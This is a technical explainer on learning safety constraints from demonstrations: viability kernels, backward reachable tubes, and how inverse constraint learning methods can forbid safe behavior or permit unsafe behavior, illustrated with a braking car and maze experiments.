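# How much safe behavior is lost when AI safety boundaries are learned from demonstrations

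## Safe sets, viability kernels and two ways to get a boundary wrong

A safety boundary separates what an AI system may do from what it may not. Engineers write some boundaries by hand, such as a speed limit for a robot that works near people. Others are hard to define precisely. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an off-road vehicle that must avoid any terrain that would flip it over. A system can instead learn such a boundary from demonstrations, which are recorded runs of a person or a program doing the task safely. Methods that infer a constraint from these runs are usually called inverse constraint learning. Language models learn many of their refusals in a comparable way, from examples of requests to accept and requests to turn down.

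A boundary learned from examples can forbid safe behavior, often because no demonstrator tried it, and it can permit behavior that ends in harm. Measuring these errors requires comparing the boundary with the set of situations that really are safe, which is called the viability kernel. When a system's mechanics are simple enough to write down, control theory provides this set exactly.

### A car and a wall

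A car driving straight at a wall can illustrate most of the vocabulary. The *state* is everything about the situation at one moment that affects what can happen next. Here it is the distance to the wall, *d*, between 0 and 150 metres, and the speed, *v*, between 0 and 30 metres per second. An *action* is what the driver can do at that moment, either hold the speed or brake at up to 8 metres per second squared. The *dynamics* are the rule that determines which state follows from a given state and action. A *policy* is a rule that chooses an action in every state, such as "hold the speed until 60 metres, then brake fully".

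The *reward* is the score for doing the task well, such as minus one point for every second until the car arrives at the wall. The requirement not to crash is a constraint, separate from the reward. A *demonstration* is a recorded run by an expert who pursues the reward without ever violating that constraint. In the formal setting of Qadri and colleagues, for example, drivers cross a forest between different starting points and destinations. Each trip has its own reward, but all trips share the constraint of not hitting the trees.

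The *failure set* contains the states in which the harm has already happened. For the car, these are the states in which it is at the wall and still moving. States outside the failure set can still be unsafe. If the car is 50 metres from the wall and moving at 30 metres per second, it will hit the wall at 10 metres per second even with the brakes fully on from that moment.

*A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the same point with a toy example that can be checked by hand. A spaceship hovers above the ground, where gravity grows stronger lower down, and the pilot can choose free fall or one of two levels of thrust. State 5 is the crash. In states 1, 2 and 3, at least one action lets the ship stay up indefinitely. In state 4 the ship is still in the air, but it is already unsafe because no thruster setting can prevent a crash.

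### The viability kernel and its complement

The viability kernel is the set of states from which at least one course of action avoids the failure set forever. For the spaceship it is {1, 2, 3}. For the car, a short calculation gives it. Full braking from speed *v* takes *v*/8 seconds at an average speed of *v*/2, so the car needs *v*²/16 metres to stop, and a state is viable exactly when

$$d \ge \frac{v^2}{16}.$$

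At 30 metres per second, that means 56.25 metres. On a plot of distance against speed, all the states fill a rectangle of area 150 × 30 = 4,500. The doomed states under the curve take up 562.5 of that area, which leaves a kernel of area 3,937.5.

The idea comes from viability theory, which the mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin and his collaborators developed more for economics and biology than for engineering. *Viability Theory* (Aubin, Bayen and Saint-Pierre, 2011) dates the field to 1976 and describes it as a mathematical translation of the title of the biologist Jacques Monod's book *Chance and Necessity*. Chance becomes a system that can develop in several ways from the same state, and necessity becomes a constraint that must hold at every instant. *A Nontechnical Presentation of Viability Theory* (Aubin, 1982) contrasts this with optimal control, which scores each trajectory and selects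 the best. Viability theory selects every trajectory that satisfies the constraints and leaves open which is best, so the two approaches differ in the same way as a constraint and a reward.

Researchers in safe control usually approach the matter from the other side. They compute the *backward reachable tube*: the states in which failure has already happened or in which no action can any longer prevent it. Write *F* for the failure set and *K* for the kernel. Then

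$$K = \{\, s_0 : \text{some policy keeps } s_t \notin F \text{ for all } t \ge 0 \,\}, \qquad \mathrm{BRT}(F) = K^{c},$$

where *s*₀ is the starting state, *s*ₜ the state at time *t* and the superscript *c* marks the complement, everything outside the set. That the two fit together without gap or overlap follows from the definitions. Either some policy avoids failure from a given state or every policy runs into it. Tabbara, Badr and Sibai (2025), in *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems*, state the same relation in the language of control, with the kernel as the largest set of safe states that a controller can keep the system inside.

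The part of the tube that has not failed yet is called the "shadow", an older term that Aubin (2011), in *Viability and Capturability*, credits to Henri Poincaré. It consists of the states inside a permitted region from which every evolution leaves that region in finite time. The whole state space is therefore made up of the failure set, its shadow and the kernel. For the car at 30 metres per second, the shadow is the last 56 metres before the wall.

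The backward reachable tube of a failure set consists of the states from which the system cannot avoid reaching that set. Heim and colleagues use a similar term, "back-reachable set", for the states from which a system *can* reach a desired target.

### Finding the kernel by deletion

The definition is awkward to check directly because it requires the system to stay safe forever. We could simulate the car or the spaceship for a thousand steps without a crash, but, as Aubin points out, a computer can produce only a finite number of steps, and nothing guarantees that we ran enough of them. We can avoid this problem by working with whole sets of states and checking a single step.

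The procedure begins with all the states that have not failed. It deletes every state from which no action leads back into the set. The deletion may leave other states stranded, because their only way out went through a state that is now gone, so the procedure runs again on what remains, and so on until a pass deletes nothing. Liniger and Lygeros (2017), in *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory*, write it in two lines, here with *f*(*s*, *a*) for the state that follows when action *a* is taken in state *s*:

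$$K^0 = \{\, s : s \notin F \,\}, \qquad K^{n+1} = \{\, s \in K^n : f(s,a) \in K^n \text{ for some action } a \,\}.$$

Under mild technical conditions, the states that survive every pass are exactly the viability kernel. This is because the system can stay among the surviving states forever if each one has an action that leads to another.

For the spaceship, the procedure finishes in one pass. It starts with states 1 to 4 and removes state 4, because every thruster setting there leads to the crash. States 1, 2 and 3 remain because each has an action that keeps the spaceship within those three states.

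The computation takes a little longer for the car. Suppose the driver chooses a braking strength once a second. At 30 metres per second, the initial set permits any distance, even one metre. The first pass deletes every state closer than 26 metres at that speed, since the car travels that far in one second of full braking. The second pass moves the limit to 44 metres, the third to 54 and the fourth to 56.25, which is the distance the car needs to stop. A fifth pass changes nothing. Over the whole rectangle, the first pass removes an area of about 341 out of the 562.5 that must be removed, and the last passes remove little.

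Stopping the deletion early can leave doomed states in the set. After two passes, the car at 50 metres and 30 metres per second still counts as safe, although it will hit the wall. *Ecosystem Viable Yields* (2011) gives the general rule that each pass approximates the kernel from above, including every safe state and perhaps some doomed ones. Any viability domain, which is a set of acceptable states that the system can always remain inside, approximates the kernel from below. It contains no doomed states but may leave out many safe ones. For more complicated systems, where the sets have no simple formula, engineers run the deletion on a grid of sample states.

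The recursion also yields the safe actions. *Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018) applies it to state-action pairs, alternately removing the pairs that lead outside the current set and the states that have no pairs left. The remaining pairs give, for each viable state, a list of the actions the system can take without leaving the kernel. Aubin calls this list the regulation map. At 100 metres and 30 metres per second, the driver can take any action for the moment, but at 56.25 metres and the same speed, only full braking is safe. In spaceship state 3, too, only one action avoids an eventual crash.

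So far the driver has had full control over what happens next. Wind, friction and other road users can be added as a disturbance, which is cautiously treated as an opponent who always picks the worst case. The *discriminating kernel* is the set of states from which the system can avoid failure whatever the opponent does. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation* (2023) defines it this way and recovers the ordinary viability kernel by leaving out the disturbance. If a damp road can cut the car's best braking to anything between 6 and 8 metres per second squared, the opponent picks 6, the condition becomes *d* ≥ *v*²/12, and the area of the safe set falls from 3,937.5 to 3,750.

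The kernel therefore depends on the dynamics as well as the failure set. With the wall in the same place, a change of road surface shifts the safety boundary by almost 19 metres at top speed. Aubin gives a more drastic example from a standard model of population growth. In continuous time, a population that starts between 0 and 1 stays between 0 and 1. In the discrete-time version, with a growth parameter above 4, the kernel of the same interval shrinks to a Cantor set, which has infinitely many points but contains no interval. Any comparison of a learned boundary with the safe set has to specify the dynamics.

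### Lost safe behavior and overreach

Suppose the car learns from a group of careful drivers who never brake harder than 3 metres per second squared. They need *v*²/6 metres to stop, so their recordings contain only states with *d* ≥ *v*²/6. At 30 metres per second they are already braking at 150 metres, and the recordings never show them any closer at that speed. The region they show has an area of 3,000.

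A learner that forbids every state missing from the demonstrations will draw its boundary along that curve. The learned constraint then rules out the region between the curve and the true limit, although the car could still stop at or before the wall from any state there. This region has an area of 937.5, which is 23.8% of the kernel. The example favors the learner because it assumes that the drivers together visit every state from which gentle braking suffices, whereas real recordings cover fewer of these states.

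Two shares describe the errors. Let *A* be the learned allowed set, the states that the learned constraint permits, and let bars stand for the size of a region. Then

$$\text{lost safe behavior} = \frac{|K \setminus A|}{|K|}, \qquad \text{overreach} = \frac{|A \setminus K|}{|A|}.$$

Lost safe behavior is the share of the kernel that the constraint forbids. Overreach is the share of the learned allowed set that is not truly safe. The denominators differ because the first measures how much safe behavior the system may still use, while the second measures how far one can trust a permission. Both shares apply equally well to policies, with the set of truly safe policies replacing the kernel.

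Here are four boundaries that a learner might draw for the car.

| Learned boundary | Allowed area | Lost safe behavior | Overreach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only what the careful drivers show (*d* ≥ *v*²/6) | 3,000 | 23.8% | 0% |
| A speed limit of 20 m/s at every distance | 3,000 | 28.0% | 5.6% |
| A limit learned on a car with better brakes (*d* ≥ *v*²/20) | 4,050 | 0% | 2.8% |
| Everything outside the failure set | 4,500 | 0% | 12.5% |

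The careful drivers' boundary and the speed limit permit regions of exactly the same size, but the speed limit forbids more safe states and permits more unsafe ones. For example, it forbids a car from driving at 25 metres per second with 140 metres of clear road ahead, and it permits 20 metres per second at a distance of 10 metres, where no brake can stop the car in time. So a small permitted set isn't necessarily safe, and a learner can be too strict and too lax at the same time. A car that brakes at 3 metres per second squared never leaves the careful drivers' region, so that region is a viability domain and has no overreach.

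Percentages like these depend on which states are counted. If the rectangle had extended to 300 metres from the wall, the kernel would have gained another 4,500 units of empty road, all of which the drivers also demonstrate, and the loss would have dropped from 23.8% to 11.1% without any change in the learned boundary. The loss also depends on the reference kernel. Measured against the damp-road kernel of 3,750, the same drivers lose 20%. Some of what looks like excess caution on a dry day is a reasonable margin on a wet one. A figure for lost safe behavior therefore means little unless one knows the region, the dynamics and the weighting behind it. The weighting matters because most real states are far from equally likely to occur.

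Safety boundaries can be too cautious even when they aren't learned from demonstrations. Heim and colleagues note that engineers who choose a safety function by hand often make it more conservative than necessary.

### What the lost region costs

Area is a poor guide to what a system has lost in practice. For that one has to bring the reward back in. The *loss in task value* is the best reward that any safe policy can earn, minus the best reward that a policy can earn while it stays inside the learned allowed set:

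$$\Delta = \max_{\pi \text{ stays in } K} J(\pi, r) \;-\; \max_{\pi \text{ stays in } A} J(\pi, r),$$

where *J*(π, *r*) is the total reward that policy π collects under the reward *r*.

Suppose a car starts 150 metres from a wall at 30 metres per second and has to come to rest at the wall as quickly as it can. The best safe policy holds that speed for 93.75 metres and then brakes fully, which takes 6.875 seconds in total. To stay within the careful drivers' region, the car has to brake at 3 metres per second squared from the start, and the trip takes 10 seconds, so the learned boundary adds 3.125 seconds. Now suppose the vehicle is a bus with standing passengers, and its reward rules out braking harder than 3 metres per second squared. Its best safe policy takes 10 seconds even without the learned boundary. The bus loses the same 23.8% of the kernel as the car but no task value, because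 its best policy never enters the lost states.

In the opposite case, a learned constraint follows the true limit at every speed but adds a margin of one metre, so that *d* must be at least 1 + *v*²/16. This removes 0.8% of the kernel, but if the task is to park against a charging plate on the wall, the car can no longer do it and loses the whole reward.

The effect of a learned constraint depends on whether the states it forbids lie on every good route to the goal. Heim and colleagues describe a walking robot that is securely inside its viability kernel while obstacles block the path to its target. The robot can stay upright indefinitely without ever reaching the target. Control theorists use a separate set for this problem, the *reach-avoid set*, which Tabbara and colleagues define as the states from which the system can reach a target in finite time without entering the failure set on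 the way. A learned constraint acts as an additional obstacle, so it can remove most of the reach-avoid set if it blocks a doorway but may leave the set unchanged if it only closes off a far corner of the room.

Some experimental evidence on how a margin affects performance comes from Liniger and Lygeros, who raced miniature cars around a track. Their planner looked a short way ahead and picked the path that made the most progress. When it discarded only the paths that left the track within its look-ahead, the fastest remaining path often ended in a state from which the car could not stay on the track. Keeping the planner inside the viability kernel removed those dead ends, and the cars did better overall, partly because the planner had fewer paths to examine and could look further ahead. A more conservative version of the kernel, which assumes the worst case for the grid's rounding errors,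 made the driving safer still but slightly increased lap times. These margins were calculated from a known model of the car, however, so they are thinner and better placed than any a learner is likely to get from a few recorded laps.

The formula for task value can give a negative loss when the learned allowed set overreaches, because the second maximum then includes policies that fail. With no constraint, the hurried car reaches the wall at full speed in 5 seconds, and the formula gives a gain of 1.875 seconds. A loss in task value is therefore meaningful only if it is reported with a figure for overreach or calculated after excluding the policies that crash.

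## How a constraint is inferred from safe demonstrations

When the learner was trained on the careful drivers at the wall, it lost 23.8% of the viability kernel because it forbade everything they never did. Besides using the recordings, most methods assume the drivers' reward is known and have either the dynamics or a simulator to practice in. They can therefore work out what an unconstrained driver would have done and look for places where the recorded drivers did something else.

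### Why a detour suggests a prohibition

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the idea with two bridges. An agent earns more reward the sooner it reaches its goal, and the lower bridge is quicker. In the real world a lion occupies that bridge, but the learner trains in a simulator without the lion. A learner that only maximizes reward therefore takes the lower bridge, while the recorded expert takes the upper one and earns less. From this difference, the learner can infer that something must have kept the expert off the lower bridge, and avoid it too without knowing about the lion.

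In general, the learner infers that an action was probably forbidden if it was available and would have earned more reward, but the expert did not take it. An untried action that would have earned less is no evidence either way, since the expert had no reason to take it. In principle, this leaves a lot of safe behavior permitted, because the learner only needs to forbid untried actions that would have earned more reward.

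The learner can infer a false constraint if its reward leaves out something the demonstrator cares about. The bus with standing passengers brakes at 3 metres per second squared for their sake. If the learner's reward counts only travel time, the driver appears to waste 3.125 seconds on the way to the wall, and the learner concludes that hard braking is off limits. A reward that included the passengers would explain the gentler braking without a constraint. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, point out that many combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations, which is why these methods usually fix the reward and infer only the constraint.

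A penalty in the reward can explain an expert's detour as well as a ban can, but the penalty can stop working when other rewards change. The survey illustrates this with an example in which the shortest path has a reward of 10 and the expert takes another path, with a reward of 9, that avoids a certain state. A penalty of 1.5 on that state would explain the choice, and so would a ban. If the reward for the second path later drops to 8, the shortest path is still worth 8.5 after the penalty, so the agent goes through the state. A ban would still keep it out. That is the right result if the state is dangerous, but if the learner inferred the ban wrongly, no reward, however large, can override it.

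*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) presents an early version of the method. They sampled trajectories that would have scored higher than the expert's and reasoned that each must break the unknown constraint in at least one state. But a trajectory passes through many states, and a ban on any one of them that the expert never visits would explain why the expert did not take it. The learner therefore needs a way to rank these candidate constraints.

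### Likelihood favors forbidding everything untried

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rank constraints by how probable they make the demonstrations. For this they need a model of the expert, and they use one in which better-paid runs are exponentially more likely:

$$P(\xi \mid C) = \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z(C)}, \qquad Z(C) = \sum_{\xi' \text{ allowed by } C} e^{R(\xi')}.$$

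Here ξ is a complete run, *R*(ξ) is its total reward, and *C* is the set of state-action pairs that the constraint forbids. The expert is "noisily optimal", meaning that an allowed run with one more point of reward is about 2.7 times as likely, and a run that breaks the constraint has probability zero. The sum *Z*(*C*) makes the probabilities of the allowed runs add up to one.

For *N* independent demonstrations, the likelihood is the product of their probabilities. The rewards in the numerators are fixed, since the demonstrations have already happened. The learner can raise the likelihood only by making *Z*(*C*) smaller, which means forbidding more, as long as it doesn't forbid any run in the recordings. Let *p* be the probability that an unconstrained expert would produce a run that *C* forbids. Then *Z* shrinks by the factor 1 − *p*, and

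$$\frac{P(\text{demonstrations} \mid C)}{P(\text{demonstrations} \mid \text{no constraint})} = \frac{1}{(1-p)^{N}}.$$

Suppose that, without the constraint, runs through states that no demonstration visits have a total probability of 40%. Forbidding those states multiplies the likelihood of ten demonstrations by 1/0.6¹⁰, or about 165, whether or not the states are dangerous.

Some of that factor is real evidence. An unconstrained expert has only a 0.6% chance of missing a region of that weight ten times in a row, so if someone had named the region beforehand, its absence from the demonstrations would be good evidence of a constraint. But the learner builds the region afterwards from whatever the demonstrations happened to miss, which makes its absence weaker evidence.

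An expert with no constraint might have a hundred equally good routes. Ten runs cover at most ten of them. Each run has a probability of 1/100, which rises to at least 1/10 if the learner forbids every route the expert did not take. The likelihood of the ten runs together then rises by a factor of at least ten billion, even though every prohibition is wrong and the learner has lost at least 90% of the safe routes. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that if the learner may choose any set of state-action pairs, the best-scoring constraint always forbids every pair missing from the demonstrations.

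### A rule for when to stop

The likelihood calculation assumes that all constraints are equally plausible. A designer can drop that assumption by restricting the search to a library of plausible constraints or by penalizing larger constraints. In the survey's version of the penalty, the learner maximizes log *p*(*C*) − α|*C*|, where *p*(*C*) is defined as before, |*C*| measures the size of the forbidden set and α is the penalty per unit of size. Searching all combinations of prohibitions takes exponentially long, so Scobee and Sastry add one prohibition at a time and stop early.

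Scobee and Sastry's procedure starts with nothing forbidden and computes how a noisily optimal expert would behave. For each state, action or feature (a labelled property of the situation, such as standing on a green tile), it computes the share of expected runs that would touch it at least once. Among the candidates that no demonstration touches, it forbids the one with the largest share. It then recomputes the expected behavior under the new prohibition and repeats the search. A new prohibition may leave some states with no permitted action, so Scobee and Sastry also apply the deletion procedure for the viability kernel, using the learned constraint as the failure set.

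After any number of rounds, the greedily chosen prohibitions cover at least 63% of the probability that the best set of the same size could have covered.

The stopping rule uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predicted distribution of runs is from the recorded one. A prohibition that removes a share *p* of the currently predicted runs lowers the divergence by −ln(1 − *p*). Scobee and Sastry stop when the best candidate lowers it by 0.1 or less, so a new prohibition has to remove more than about 9.5% of the runs still predicted.

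In the example with the hundred routes, each route carries 1% of the probability, so the learner forbids nothing. Forbidding a single bridge that carries 40% would lower the divergence by 0.51, so the bridge passes easily. If the same 40% is spread over forty states on separate routes, none of them passes, even if all forty are deadly. The rule therefore avoids forbidding safe behavior that the expert happened to skip, but it also misses real prohibitions on states that each carry little probability.

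The threshold stays the same however many demonstrations there are, so a learner with few demonstrations is more likely to prohibit something safe. An unconstrained expert has a 37% chance of never visiting a state of borderline weight in ten runs, but only a 0.005% chance in a hundred runs. Consistent with this, Scobee and Sastry found in a simulated grid world that false prohibitions became rarer with more demonstrations and more common with a lower threshold. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the predictions closely matched the demonstrations, but many of the learned prohibitions were false.

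That grid world had nine by nine cells, and the agent had to cross from the bottom left to the bottom right. From 100 demonstrations, the procedure found constraints of every kind present, including a feature, an action and some states. It missed the ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. An agent heading for the bottom right would hardly ever make that move, so its absence from the demonstrations was weak evidence of a ban. Missing the ban does no harm while the goal stays in the bottom right, but if the goal were in the top left corner, the agent would have reason to make the forbidden move and the learned constraints would allow it.

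Scobee and Sastry also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on a floor divided into one-foot-square cells. They learned the reward from walks without the obstacle. The procedure detected an obstacle in the middle of the floor, but it missed some of the obstacle's cells and forbade three empty ones. The missed cells mattered little on this route because the other prohibitions already made walkers unlikely to enter them. A lower threshold might have caught the missed cells but also forbidden more empty ones.

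### The neural version

Checking candidates one by one is practical for 81 cells but not for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot whose state consists of 113 continuous numbers. Anwar and colleagues therefore replaced the list of candidates with a neural network, ζ, which takes a state and an action and returns a rating between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (permitted). The rating of a whole run, ζ(τ), is the product of the ratings of its steps.

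Training alternates between two jobs. First the learner trains a policy that earns as much reward as it can while the current network approves of nearly everything it does. Then the network changes in the direction

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla \log \zeta(\tau_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \nabla \log \zeta(\hat\tau_j),$$

where the τᵢ are the expert's runs and the τ̂ⱼ the learner's. The first term raises the ratings of what the expert does and the second lowers the ratings of what the learner does. Where both do the same thing equally often, the terms cancel, so the network comes to forbid what the learner does and the expert doesn't.

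The method has the same likelihood as Scobee and Sastry's and the same tendency to forbid too much. It replaces their stopping rule with a penalty, δ times the sum of |1 − ζ(τ)| over the expert's and the learner's runs, which grows as the network rates those runs as less permitted. The penalty covers only those runs, so the network's rating is extrapolation in any region that neither the expert nor the learner visits.

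In the experiments, Ant and a two-legged robot called HalfCheetah earned reward for distance from the origin or distance covered. Running backwards was easier for them, but the hidden constraint forbade going more than three units backwards. The method matched the expert's reward and safety, as did another method adapted from GAIL, an imitation method that trains a network to distinguish the learner's behavior from the expert's.

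The difference appeared only when Anwar and colleagues moved the constraints learned on Ant to two other robots, a simple point that had to run in circles and an Ant with two disabled legs. With the GAIL-based constraint, the new robots never broke the true rule, but they earned less than robots trained without a constraint, even though the test ended a run at the first violation. The same happened with a plain classifier trained to separate expert runs from unconstrained ones. Anwar and colleagues conclude that both constraints forbade too many state-action pairs. Their own constraint let the new robots perform at the expert's level.

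On the original training task, the GAIL-based constraint looked as good as the better one because both allowed the expert's own route. Counting violations on that task would therefore have missed the lost safe behavior completely.

### A game between a policy and a constraint

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, dropped the probabilistic model of the expert. They assume that the true constraint, *c*\*, belongs to some known class 𝓕 of candidates. The learner can't tell which candidate is the true one, so it looks for the best-paid policy that is at least as safe as the expert under all of them:

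$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi, r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\pi, c) \le J(\pi_E, c) \ \text{ for every } c \in \mathcal{F}.$$

*J*(π, *c*) is the total cost that the policy π runs up under the constraint *c*, just as *J*(π, *r*) is its total reward, and π with the subscript *E* is the expert's policy. With a weight λ that converts violations into lost points, the problem becomes a game:

$$\max_{c \in \mathcal{F}} \; \max_{\lambda > 0} \; \min_{\pi} \; J(\pi_E, r - \lambda c) - J(\pi, r - \lambda c).$$

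One player is a program that chooses the policy and tries to earn as much as possible after fines. The other chooses the constraint, and tries to make the fines fall on the learner and spare the expert. They take turns:

1. Start with any constraint from the class.
2. Train the policy with the highest reward whose cost under the current constraint is no greater than the expert's.
3. Choose the constraint that best separates all the policies trained so far from the expert, with a regularizing term that keeps it from jumping about.
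4. Go back to step 2. After a set number of rounds, keep the constraint that does best on validation data.

Suppose the lower bridge takes one minute, swimming takes two, the upper bridge three and the road around the lake five. In the first round, the learner runs across the lower bridge. The expert never does, so the constraint player forbids it. In the second round, the learner swims, and the constraint player forbids that too. In the third, the learner takes the upper bridge, as the expert does, so the constraint player has nothing left to penalize. The learner has never tried the road around the lake, so it remains allowed.

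In practice it may not, because programs that train policies usually reward some randomness, so the learner eventually tries every route, including the slow ones. The constraint player then gains by forbidding everything the expert did not do. Kim and colleagues say their method can fail this way with a single task.

The learner also needs a place to practice. In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) count this among the main weaknesses of methods that train by reinforcement learning, because these methods often need a lot of trial and error, and the trials may be unsafe. The game is still in use. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) adopts the version of the game for several tasks, and Qadri and colleagues use it in their proof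 that such methods recover a backward reachable tube.

### What the game guarantees

For a single task, Kim and colleagues prove that at least one of the constraints produced in the loop yields a policy π with

$$J(\pi, c^*) \le J(\pi_E, c^*) + \bar\varepsilon\, T \qquad \text{and} \qquad J(\pi, r) \ge J(\pi_E, r).$$

*T* is the number of steps in a run, and ε̄ is the constraint player's average regret, or how much it lost per round by not knowing the best single constraint from the start. This regret approaches zero as the number of rounds grows. If each step has a cost of at most one unit, a regret of 0.01 allows up to 10 units of extra cost in a run of 1,000 steps.

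In the proof, the expert always satisfies the learned constraint because the expert's own cost sets the limit, so the best policy within that limit gets at least as much reward as the expert. The safety argument relies on the true constraint being one of the candidates. If the learner kept violating it more than the expert does, the constraint player could have scored well by choosing it, and a player with little regret can't have missed that choice for long.

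The learner is therefore guaranteed to match the expert in safety and reward, but not to recover the true constraint. If two candidate constraints differ only in states that the expert never visits, the demonstrations can't distinguish between them. The guarantee also doesn't limit how much safe behavior is lost. A constraint that forbids everything except the expert's exact route satisfies both inequalities. In the wall example, the best safe policy takes 6.875 seconds, but a learner that takes 10 seconds because the careful drivers did still meets the guarantee in full.

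How much safe behavior is lost depends on 𝓕, the class of candidate constraints. If 𝓕 includes a separate constraint against each state-action pair, the learner can't visit any pair more often than the expert does. All runs have the same number of steps, so the learner and the expert make the same total number of visits, and the original problem therefore forces the learner to match the expert's frequencies exactly. A narrow class limits the loss much as Scobee and Sastry's threshold does, but the designer has to know the constraint's form beforehand.

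The first experiments used very narrow classes of constraints, limited to linear functions of Ant's speed or position. Ant had to obey either a speed limit of 0.75 or a sloping boundary on its position. From 20 demonstrations, the error in the slope of the boundary fell from 0.052 after the first round to 0.000 after the tenth, and the error in the speed limit fell from 0.249 to 0.006. In the speed task, the learner earned slightly more reward than the expert but also violated the limit slightly more. When Kim and colleagues added random noise to the expert's actions, the learner no longer recovered the exact constraint, but its policy still outperformed the noisy expert and was just as safe.

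Kim and colleagues also worked out when the demonstrations determine the true constraint. How often a policy visits each state-action pair can be represented as a point in a space with one dimension per pair. A constraint is a flat boundary in this space between safe and unsafe policies. Fixing a flat boundary in *d* dimensions requires *d* independent points, so the learner needs as many different experts as there are state-action pairs. Each expert must be optimal for its own reward, none may be a mixture of the others, and all must lie exactly on the boundary. A ten-by-ten grid with four moves per cell would need 400 such experts. Kim and colleagues consider this requirement too demanding, and also unnecessary if the learner will only have reason to visit part of the space.

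### Ten tasks in one maze

To counter excess caution, they use several tasks that share a constraint, each with its own reward and expert. In every round, the learner trains one policy per task, and the constraint player chooses a single constraint for all the policies from those that every expert satisfies.

With enough tasks, the learner is also guaranteed to approximately match the experts' safety and reward on new tasks, averaged over the distribution the old tasks came from. But the number of tasks needed is large. For runs of 50 steps, a thousand candidate constraints and 95% confidence, estimating each candidate's average score to within one unit would require about 53,000 tasks by the inequality in the proof.

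Kim and colleagues used ten tasks in a maze they built for the Ant robot on a ten-by-ten grid. The robot could pass through the walls, but each step inside one incurred a one-unit penalty. It started in the top left or bottom left corner, and each task had a different goal cell in the rightmost column. For comparison, they trained a constraint on one task alone. They also trained ten single-task constraints and combined their outputs, both by averaging and by taking the maximum. They published the results as maps of zeros and ones, so readers can count the errors cell by cell. The true maze has 36 wall cells and 64 free cells.

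| Learned constraint | Free cells wrongly forbidden | Lost safe behavior | Goal cells forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task | 15 | 23% | 7 of 10 |
| Average of ten single-task constraints | 16 | 25% | 6 of 10 |
| Maximum of ten single-task constraints | 33 | 52% | 10 of 10 |
| One constraint trained on all ten tasks | 0 | 0% | 0 of 10 |

The percentages use the 64 free cells as the viability kernel, which is reasonable if one ignores the robot's momentum, because the robot can then always turn back. All four maps forbid every wall cell, so overreach is zero and the maps differ only in how much safe space they also forbid. The single-task constraint forbids less than a quarter of the free cells but makes seven of the ten tasks impossible.

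Six of the 15 cells that the network wrongly forbids form the corridor between the right-hand wall and the edge of the maze. The network seems to have learned the real wall and extended it sideways, where no demonstration showed that the cells were safe.

Combining the ten networks' outputs doesn't help, because an output doesn't include the reason a cell was allowed or forbidden. For example, a cell in the top right corner lies on the way to one or two goals. Experts on the other tasks have no reason to go there, so the networks trained on those tasks have no evidence that the cell is safe, and many of them forbid it. In the average, they outweigh the network whose training data includes an expert crossing the cell. Taking the maximum is worse, because one network wrongly forbidding a cell is enough to rule it out, so the errors of all ten networks accumulate.

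Joint training fits one constraint to all ten experts at once, so the constraint can't forbid a cell that any of them visited. A single recorded visit shows that a cell is permitted, even if the other nine experts never went there. Another way to combine the ten networks' verdicts, which Kim and colleagues do not report, is to forbid only the cells that all ten forbid. A single visit could then keep a cell permitted, but a single network that had never encountered a particular wall in training could also make that wall permitted for everyone.

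The zero in the last row needs some caution. Each map entry averages 100,000 points in a cell and is cut off at 0.5, so small errors inside a cell don't show, and Kim and colleagues say only that they recovered the walls approximately. The goals covered the whole rightmost column, and the learner planned its routes on the same ten-by-ten grid used to build the maze. Efficient experts also have little reason to enter every free cell, so the network probably identified some of those cells by generalizing well, although the same kind of network generalized badly on the single task.

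Both the neural method and the game judge one state and action at a time. *ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) tested them on rules about order, such as avoiding blue regions until reaching a green one. In new environments, both methods broke the rules in more than 85.9% of runs. An expert who has been to green may walk through blue, so a constraint that depends only on the current position must either permit blue at all times or contradict the demonstrations. The methods failed because their description of the state left out whether the agent had already been to green. The paper's own method includes this history in the state, and it broke the rules least often.

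## What demonstrations can and cannot prove about untried behavior

The greedy search, the neural method and the constraint game all produce a best guess at the constraint. Some conclusions need no guessing. If every expert was safe, certain policies that no expert tried must be safe as well. If the experts were also efficient, certain cheaper alternatives must be unsafe, because the experts would otherwise have used them. With *K* again standing for everything that is truly safe,

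$$\text{proved safe} \;\subseteq\; K \;\subseteq\; \text{not proved unsafe}.$$

Some behavior can't be proved either safe or unsafe, so a designer has to choose a default for it. If the learner forbids all such behavior, it never permits anything unsafe, but it loses any safe behavior that it couldn't prove safe. Permitting it all preserves that safe behavior but also allows any unsafe behavior that the learner couldn't rule out.

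### Safety as a budget

Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) adopt the cautious default in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*. Their method, CoCoRL, needs safe demonstrations and a list of features, which are measurable properties of a step that might matter for safety. Unlike most of the methods described so far, it doesn't require the experts' rewards to be known.

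The setting is a *constrained Markov decision process*. It has the usual states, actions, dynamics and reward, plus one or more costs, each with a budget. A policy π is safe if its expected total cost of every kind *j* stays within the budget *b*ⱼ:

$$J_j(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, c_j(s_t, a_t)\Big] \le b_j.$$

The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that gives later steps less weight, so that the sum stays finite. A cost budget is a looser definition of safety than the viability kernel because it allows a policy to incur some cost. If the budget is zero, any behavior that incurs a cost is forbidden.

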